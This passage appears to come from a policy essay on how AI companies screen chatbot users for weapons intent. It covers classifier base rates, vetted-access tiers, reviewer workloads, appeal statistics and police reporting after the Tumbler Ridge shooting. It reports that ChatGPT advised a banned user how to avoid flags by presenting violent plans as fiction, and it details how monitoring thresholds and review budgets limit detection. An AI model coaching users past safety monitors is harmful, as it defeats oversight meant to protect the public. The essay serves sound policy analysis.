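Suppose everyone in the advanced biology group applies, and vetting admits 90% of the honest users and 10% of the weapons-seekers. These rates are invented. The classifier then screens the rejected applicants, with 99% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate.

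| Group | Honest users | Weapons-seekers | Share who are weapons-seekers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All advanced biology users | 999,500 | 500 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Admitted | 899,550 | 50 | 1 in 18,000 |
| Turned down | 99,950 | 450 | 1 in 223 |
| Turned down, then flagged | 4,998 | 446 | 1 in 12 |

Vetting raises precision among the specialists who remain unvetted from about 1% to 8%, mostly by removing the people whom the classifier most often mistakes for weapons-seekers. This gain depends on nearly all honest specialists joining. If only half of them gained access and outcomes for weapons-seekers stayed the same, precision would be below 2%. Vetting also has a base-rate problem, since 99.6% of rejected applicants would be honest.

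One of OpenAI's several schemes, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, invites organisations to apply to use its mainline models for work such as vaccine development, diagnostics and public health. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and their research must fit their institution's mission. The institution must have ways to report misconduct, controls such as regular access reviews, and a named person responsible for insider threats. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours of suspecting misuse.

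OpenAI separately restricts access to GPT-Rosalind, its most capable model for life sciences research, which it launched in April 2026 as a preview for selected enterprise customers. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), access is for organisations that do legitimate research, aim to improve human health and have strong security and governance. OpenAI's *Request access* calls the preview a limited release for eligible institutions. OpenAI also offers advanced tools to vetted developers and governments working on biological defence, according to its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

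Anthropic exempted some users from its classifiers as early as 2025, when it first set out its stricter safeguards. Its current scheme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. Vetted life scientists can use Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as the publicly available Fable 5.2 but with different safeguards. How much of the model's ability in biology a user can reach therefore depends on vetting.

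Anthropic tested the access tiers in its equivalent scheme for cybersecurity by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten hacking challenges, five times each, under each tier's safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under the tier for defenders, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under the tier for professional teams that simulate attacks, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. Biology safeguards could behave differently, but the test shows how much a company relies on its vetting when it opens a higher tier.

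Neither OpenAI's application page nor Anthropic's page on Mythos 5.2 gives the number of biologists admitted. The nearest figure is for Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity scheme that Anthropic extended to about 150 new organisations. If a biology scheme admitted 150 institutions with 100 biologists each, it would cover 15,000 people, or 1.5% of the million specialists in the example. Those scientists would benefit a great deal, but precision for everyone else would stay at about 1%.

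### Objections to trusted access

Schemes that vet organisations can exclude good scientists who don't belong to one. OpenAI asks applicants for an institutional affiliation, and its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted version of its services only to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Anthropic's cybersecurity scheme considers individual researchers for its defensive tier if they have a record of reporting vulnerabilities, but they can't currently join the tier for simulated attacks. A biology scheme could similarly accept a publication record in place of an employer, though this would favour established scientists over students.

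Foreign scientists face further barriers. For a time in 2026, US export controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the technology news site DIGIT. After the government lifted the controls, Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. Anthropic also doesn't offer Claude in some countries, so scientists there can't apply, however respectable their work is. When they use resellers or false locations instead, concealment becomes weaker evidence of bad intent, which makes screening less precise.

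Vetting also lets in some insiders who seek weapons, 50 in the table, and they gain a more helpful model than they could have had otherwise. If the company screened the admitted users with the same classifier, only about one flag in 910 would be correct, because vetting has made weapons-seekers so rare among them. The company therefore depends on the institution to notice a dishonest employee, which is presumably why OpenAI asks for a named person to watch for one. Vetting also has a deterrent effect that the table leaves out, because insiders have given the company their real names and employers.

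An institution's word is weak evidence if the institution is running the weapons programme. A military laboratory could truthfully say that a project on viral immune evasion fits its mission, and most of the scientists it vouched for might believe the work was defensive, as most of those at Biopreparat did. Anthropic cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes. A company can refuse institutions in those countries, but that would also exclude their honest scientists.

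Users a company turns down can also go to a less guarded model, as those on the chikungunya platform did. The platform's developer wrote a test to check that requests Claude normally refused didn't reach Claude. Restrictions can still reduce the help these users get if the other models are weaker, as they were in the avian influenza case.

How long that advantage lasts depends partly on whether rivals can copy the guarded models. Anthropic accuses several Chinese AI companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and training their own models on them. It says a model trained this way can gain dangerous abilities in biology even if few of the answers concern the subject, and that Claude's safeguards don't carry over. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying Claude, but if it is right, an applicant it turned down could eventually get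 similar help from a model that requires no vetting.

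## How many flags people can review, and when a user is reported

Automated tests can reduce the number of flags, but people still have to read the rest. In the billion-user example, the classifier flags about 501,000 users a week. At five minutes each, reading them takes about 41,700 hours, or 40 hours each for about 1,040 reviewers. If breaks, training and holidays leave each reviewer 30 hours a week for reading, the company needs about 1,390.

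A second automated test like the one described earlier would leave 5,891 users, 891 of them weapons-seekers. These cases are harder because the test has already cleared the easy ones. If each takes a specialist an hour, the company needs about 147 specialists. That is about a seventh of the hours, but the specialists could be much harder to hire because they must know enough virology or toxicology to tell a strange experiment from an ordinary one.

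The estimate depends heavily on how long each review takes. The $50 per review assumed earlier would buy roughly an hour of somebody's time, and spending an hour on each of the 501,000 flags would take about 12,500 reviewers. The estimate also depends on whom the classifier wrongly flags. If its 0.05% error rate applies to each query and everyone sends ten a week, it flags about five million users, and even five-minute reviews would take 10,400 people. But if it flags the same innocent users every week and the company records whom it has cleared, most of the 1,040 reviewers would have little to do after the first week.

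### Setting the threshold from the review budget

A company usually can't hire reviewers as fast as a classifier can produce flags, so it may have to work backwards. The *review budget* is the number of flags that its reviewers can examine in a given time. Pramod and colleagues assume that a company can afford only a fixed number of false positives, and look for the monitor and threshold that catch the most harm within that limit. When nearly all flags are false, the highest false-positive rate a company can afford is approximately its review budget, B, divided by the number of users, N:

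f ≈ B / N

A hundred reviewers who spend five minutes on each flag can read 48,000 a week. With a billion users, the company must therefore set the threshold to flag no more than about 0.0048% of innocent users, roughly a tenth of the rate in the example.

Reviewers who read only a tenth of the flags can find more than a tenth of the weapons-seekers by starting with the highest scores. Suppose the scores of weapons-seekers and innocent users follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give 99% sensitivity at a false-positive rate of 0.05%. The top 48,000 flags would include 956 of the 990 flagged weapons-seekers. The other 453,000 would include only 34, or about one in 13,000 flags, so the last 940 reviewers would add very little.

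Assuming that scores follow bell curves probably makes the ranking look better than it is. As a pessimistic alternative, suppose 100,000 innocent users are hard negatives, such as virologists, whose scores are spread exactly like those of the weapons-seekers, and all other innocent users score lower. Ranking then removes the easy cases but can't distinguish weapons-seekers from hard negatives.

| Reviewers | Flags read each week | Weapons-seekers reached, bell curves | Weapons-seekers reached, 100,000 hard negatives |
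|---|---|---|---|
| 1,040 | 501,000 | 990 | 990 |
| 100 | 48,000 | 956 | 471 |
| 10 | 4,800 | 874 | 47 |

A company can tell whether to hire more reviewers if it knows which column applies to it. It could find out, at least for imitation cases, by checking where conversations faked by experts rank.

The order of review should depend on the possible harm as well as the score, which estimates only how likely a conversation is to be dangerous. A one-in-1,000 chance that somebody is growing a pandemic virus may deserve attention before a one-in-50 chance that somebody wants ricin. Multiplying each probability by the possible harm would put the virus first, although the size of the harm is a guess.

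The company also has to adjust the threshold as traffic changes. If the threshold stays fixed and flags exceed review capacity by 10%, the backlog grows by a week's work every ten weeks. To keep flags within capacity, the company has to raise the threshold whenever innocent people ask more alarming questions, as they might after a film about an epidemic. Reviewers would then miss some weapons-seekers they would have seen the week before. A backlog of a few days is probably tolerable for biology, if OpenAI is right that an attacker needs weeks or months of help, but it could be disastrous when a user is planning a shooting.

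### What review costs the people reviewed

Whenever a false flag reaches a reviewer, a stranger reads an innocent person's conversation. In the example this happens to 500,000 people a week. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and a reviewer who wants to know why someone asked about toxins may have to read that too. Reading more of the account can help reviewers make better judgements, but it also intrudes further on the person's privacy.

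OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access to user information, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. These rules reduce the risk of a leak but don't stop a reviewer from reading the conversation. An automated second test does more for privacy, since it spares about 495,000 innocent people a week from human review. Some users will object to software searching their conversations at all, but most would presumably mind that less than a person reading them.

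### What companies publish about their reviewers

When OpenAI's reviewers refer a case for closer investigation, the company rates the risk of the case against structured criteria. OpenAI's description of the review process doesn't include how many reviewers there are, how many flags they read or how long they spend on each.

According to OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report*, which covers most of 2024 and is named after the EU's Digital Services Act, an automated system counted each account's violations and sent warnings, but manual review typically identified the individual violations that could lead to a user losing the account. A human also read each appeal. The act requires companies to report on the people they employ for moderation. But OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* describes data on moderation in general, and only within the EU, so even an exact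 headcount would not show how many reviewers could judge a question about viral genetics.

Anthropic relies on AI to screen conversations first. According to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the classifiers are versions of Claude, each prompted or trained to detect particular violations, and several can monitor one conversation at once.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 438,000 a week, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Reviewing each ban for five minutes would have taken about 910 full-time reviewers, so software presumably made most of these decisions. Anthropic also received 398,000 appeals in those six months, which 32 reviewers could have read at the same pace.

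The bans cover every kind of violation, including use from countries that Anthropic doesn't serve. The company doesn't break them down by reason, so outsiders can't tell how many concerned biology. The January 2026 edition of the same page lists 1.45 million bans for the previous half-year. A nearly eightfold rise in six months is more likely to reflect fake accounts or a change in enforcement than a surge in dangerous users, though the figures don't show the cause.

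### Why successful appeals don't measure precision

Anthropic reversed 42,000 of 398,000 appealed bans (10.6%) in the first half of 2026. It reversed 1,700 of 52,000 (3.3%) in the previous half-year and 1,500 of 36,000 (4.2%) in the second half of 2024, according to Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). These percentages cover only appealed bans, so they are not error rates for all bans and don't show that about nine bans in ten are correct.

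But only about 3.5% of the users banned in early 2026 appealed, and they may differ from the rest. Someone running thousands of fake accounts can open new ones more easily than appeal. Innocent users may not know they can appeal, or may switch to another chatbot instead. If half of all wrongly banned users appealed and won, 42,000 reversals would mean 84,000 wrongful bans, or 0.7% of all bans. If only one in 50 did, the number would be 2.1 million, or 18%.

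The person deciding an appeal can also be wrong. A reviewer who can't check what users say may believe a weapons-seeker who claims to work on vaccines, or disbelieve a real vaccine researcher. Some decisions are also reversed for reasons other than a mistake about the user, such as a change in the company's rules.

Comparing companies doesn't solve this. The European Commission reports that online platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed through the platforms' own procedures under the Digital Services Act. Many of those decisions concern single posts, which are easy to restore. Anthropic's lower reversal rate could mean that it makes fewer mistakes or that it is more reluctant to admit them.

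A company could get a better estimate by sending a random sample of bans to independent reviewers, whether or not the users appealed. For biology bans, this would measure content precision well, but it would measure intent precision only as far as the reviewers could establish what each user wanted.

### When companies report on a large scale

AI companies already report one kind of offence in large numbers. US law requires them to report any child sexual abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a clearing house that reviews the reports and passes them to the police. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*, and Anthropic made 15,079. Spending half an hour on each of OpenAI's reports would take about 61 investigators working full time for the whole six months.

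The totals overstate the number of offenders. OpenAI's *Report on Child Safety Reporting* explains that several reports can concern the same user or the same image, and that the count includes follow-up reports.

These reports generally start from much better evidence than a biology flag does. About 84% of Anthropic's reports came from hash matching, which compares an uploaded image with digital fingerprints of known illegal images. A classifier that looks for new material produced another 13%. The images are illegal whatever the uploader's motive, so a company can decide whether to report one by looking at the file. Nobody could compile a similar list of forbidden questions for dual-use biology.

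In the billion-user example, a company that sent all its biology flags straight to the police would send about 13 million in six months, roughly 100 times the number of OpenAI's child-abuse reports. Only one in 506 would be correct, and the police would have to sort through them with less information about each user than the company had.

A badly designed legal duty could push companies to report too many users. If the law punished a company for failing to report a dangerous user but not for reporting an innocent one, its lawyers would advise it to report whenever in doubt. Banks that must report suspicious transactions have the same incentive. More reporting would protect the company even if it made the police slower to find the serious cases.

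### Tumbler Ridge

The best-known decision not to report a ChatGPT user involved a mass shooter rather than a biological threat. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, and then herself. The dead included her mother, her stepbrother and five pupils at a nearby school. Police alleged that she also injured about 25 people, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

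OpenAI had banned her account the previous June. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, explained that an automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers. The reviewers considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned her but did not report her, because they had not found "credible and imminent planning".

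OpenAI has not made the conversations public. According to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, the magazine Mother Jones reported in September 2026 that the company had banned her for discussing an attack on a famous, real shopping mall. She then opened a second account, where the magazine said ChatGPT advised her on how to avoid another flag by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but it found this account only after the police released her name.

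The classifier and the reviewers both identified her as having broken the rules on violence, so a more sensitive classifier would have made no difference in June 2025. The decision depended on how much evidence OpenAI required before telling the police. The reviewers may have applied the company's rule correctly, and the rule may have been too strict, although Marc Miller, the minister who later introduced a bill on chatbots, called the outcome "an egregious human error".

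Nobody can judge the rule from this case alone, because we don't know how many other banned accounts looked equally alarming that year. If there were 1,000 such accounts and only one belonged to a future killer, reporting all of them would have meant 999 reports on people who did not go on to kill, though some of those people might still have needed help or a visit. Without the actual count, we can't say whether the company missed an obvious danger or one that stands out only in hindsight.

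### How OpenAI changed its rule

OpenAI had begun to loosen its criteria before the letter. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases, and a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company may report them. O'Leary wrote that under the new rule OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks of the automated system's thresholds.

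Evan Solomon, the minister who received the letter, replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. By September, OpenAI was in direct contact with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police's cybercrime centre and had reviewed past cases. Solomon's office said it was too early to call this sufficient, and Canada's AI Safety Institute was still examining OpenAI's practices.

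OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). That is about 15 a week, from a service with more than 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI gives no breakdown and no figure for an earlier quarter, so the number doesn't show how much the looser rule increased reporting, how many referrals concerned biology, or how many were justified. The company plans to publish its first regular report on the subject in early 2027.

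OpenAI also announced steps that stop short of calling the police. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation in which somebody seems fixated on violence, and the company may temporarily pause an account after several such endings. If recent chats contain warning signs, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that could be misused. These measures harm an innocent user much less than a police visit would, so they can be justified at much lower precision.

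### From a shooting to a biological weapon

The Tumbler Ridge case shows that a ban may achieve little when a user can open a second account. Someone seeking a weapon could do the same, and could also learn from the first ban which questions to avoid.

OpenAI's test of imminence is also poorly suited to biological weapons. A person with a gun can attack within hours of deciding to, whereas someone seeking a biological weapon may spend months learning to grow an organism. He wouldn't pose an imminent danger for most of that time, even though this is when the police would have the best chance of stopping him. Under this test, OpenAI reported none of the hundreds of users it banned for asking about biological weapons and poisons. If the company wants to catch such people early, it needs a rule based on how serious and credible the danger is, with less weight on how soon it might come.

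Police can also investigate a possible shooter more easily. Officers can ask about guns and check their own records. Van Rootselaar had a history of mental health contacts with the police, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. A report from OpenAI would have let officers combine that history with the flagged conversations, and the two together are far more worrying than either alone. Officers who visited a virologist would probably find no such records and would need a scientist to tell them whether anything in the laboratory freezer was suspicious.

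Evidence of intent is also likely to be weaker in bioweapons cases. Van Rootselaar reportedly discussed a particular target, while a careful person seeking a bioweapon might discuss only protein chemistry. The case is therefore most informative about users who state a violent purpose. Low precision is much less of an obstacle for these users, because very few innocent people write such things in earnest, though novelists and angry teenagers do write them.

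### What a lower reporting threshold does

The second automated test leaves 5,891 users, 891 of them weapons-seekers and 5,000 innocent. Suppose specialists study each case and the company reports to the police everyone whose case looks bad enough. With a strict threshold, it reports 20% of the weapons-seekers and 0.1% of the innocent users. With a moderate one, it reports 60% and 2%, and with a loose one, 90% and 20%. These rates are invented, but with any real rates, reporting more of the weapons-seekers would also mean reporting more of the innocent users.

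| Reporting threshold | Weapons-seekers reported | Weapons-seekers not reported | Innocent users reported | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 178 | 713 | 5 | 97% |
| Moderate | 535 | 356 | 100 | 84% |
| Loose | 802 | 89 | 1,000 | 45% |

Moving from the strict threshold to the moderate one adds 357 weapons-seekers and 95 innocent people to those reported, or about one innocent person for every four weapons-seekers. Moving from the moderate threshold to the loose one adds another 267 weapons-seekers and 900 innocent people, or more than three innocent people for every weapons-seeker. The company should therefore apply the cost rule to the extra reports from each step, not to the average across all reports.

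These precision figures look good partly because the example assumes 1,000 weapons-seekers. If there were 100, the company would report just as many innocent people but a tenth as many weapons-seekers. Only 7% of reports would be correct with the loose threshold, and moving to it from the moderate threshold would add about 34 reports on innocent people for each additional weapons-seeker reported.

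The loose threshold produces about 1,800 reports a week, more than 100 times OpenAI's recent rate for all kinds of violence combined. Over a year, it would report about 52,000 innocent people if none were reported twice. Even the strict threshold produces 183 reports a week, 12 times OpenAI's rate. OpenAI isn't necessarily reporting too few people, because there may be far fewer weapons-seekers than the example assumes.

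### The case for reporting more

Unlike a company, the police can interview a suspect, look for materials, and ask a judge for a search warrant. A company that bans a dangerous user and tells nobody leaves him free to carry on elsewhere, and may lose the best chance to watch what he does.

A report also doesn't have to lead to an arrest. An officer may be able to clear an innocent person the same day with only a phone call or a database check. Many people would accept that burden themselves, and think it reasonable to impose on others, to avoid a small chance of an attack that could kill thousands. If an attack did happen, the victims' relatives would not be comforted to learn that the company had protected the attacker's privacy.

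It is also doubtful that a company should make this decision alone. It has a commercial interest in keeping its users' trust and avoiding embarrassing disclosures, and until something goes wrong, outsiders can't see what it chose not to report. The government of British Columbia, survivors and witnesses are suing OpenAI for negligence over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The province's attorney general said the company had refused to give the government the killer's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The police, who have separate legal powers, said every company they had asked for information had complied. OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the case (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

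### The case for reporting less

People tell chatbots things they would not tell anyone else, including that they are furious or frightened by their own thoughts. Some will stop if they believe a chatbot may call the police, possibly including people it could have calmed down or sent to a doctor. OpenAI has argued that "over-enforcement" could distress young people and invade their privacy, according to MobileSyrup (2026). That risk is real, although the company had an obvious reason to raise it after Tumbler Ridge.

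A mistaken report can do lasting damage. A visit by armed officers can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. A scientist whose name enters a police file may have trouble getting a visa or a security clearance, and may never learn why. In some countries the police are a danger to the person reported, so a company with users worldwide would have to decide which governments it trusts with a report on a dissident chemist.

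More reporting may also catch mainly careless users, since someone serious about getting a weapon could run a model on their own computer. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, a column written after the shooting, Geist (2026) favours requiring AI companies to be open about their practices over making them report more users to the police.

A company can put less strain on both interests by preserving a banned account's records without reporting the user, and handing them over if the police ask with good reason. The police then start from a known suspect. OpenAI received 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026. In the previous half-year it received ten and disclosed data in only one of those cases, according to its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*. But preserving records helps only if someone outside the company already suspects the user, and that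 may not happen until after an attack.

### Laws and bills

US law doesn't generally require AI companies to report users who ask about biological weapons, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. Each company decides whether to ban the user, investigate further or contact the authorities, so two companies could treat the same conversation differently.

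Canada's Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would require chatbot providers to be transparent about their thresholds for reporting users in a crisis, including those who intend to harm somebody else, according to Canadian Heritage's *Government of Canada introduces legislation* (2026). It would also create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. According to CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots*, officials said the bill could take a year to pass and the regulator another 18 months to set up. The rules might therefore not take full effect until the end of 2028. Critics quoted in the same article said the bill lacked detail and would be easy to get around.

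British Columbia's attorney general also wants the Criminal Code changed to make companies and the people who run them more clearly accountable for what an AI does. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, talks between Solomon and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly centred on letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether the police should know. A handful of people could do this at OpenAI's recent rate of about 15 referrals a week worldwide, but not for half a million flags.

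Publishing a threshold would let the public argue about whether it is too strict, but it might also tell attackers how much they can say before being reported. It wouldn't show how often reports are correct. To learn that, a company needs the police to tell it what they found. Airport security officers rarely got this feedback after passing on suspicions. A law could require the police to return at least a simple result for each report, such as whether they found evidence of a plan, so that the company could adjust its threshold based on those results rather than in reaction to the latest disaster.
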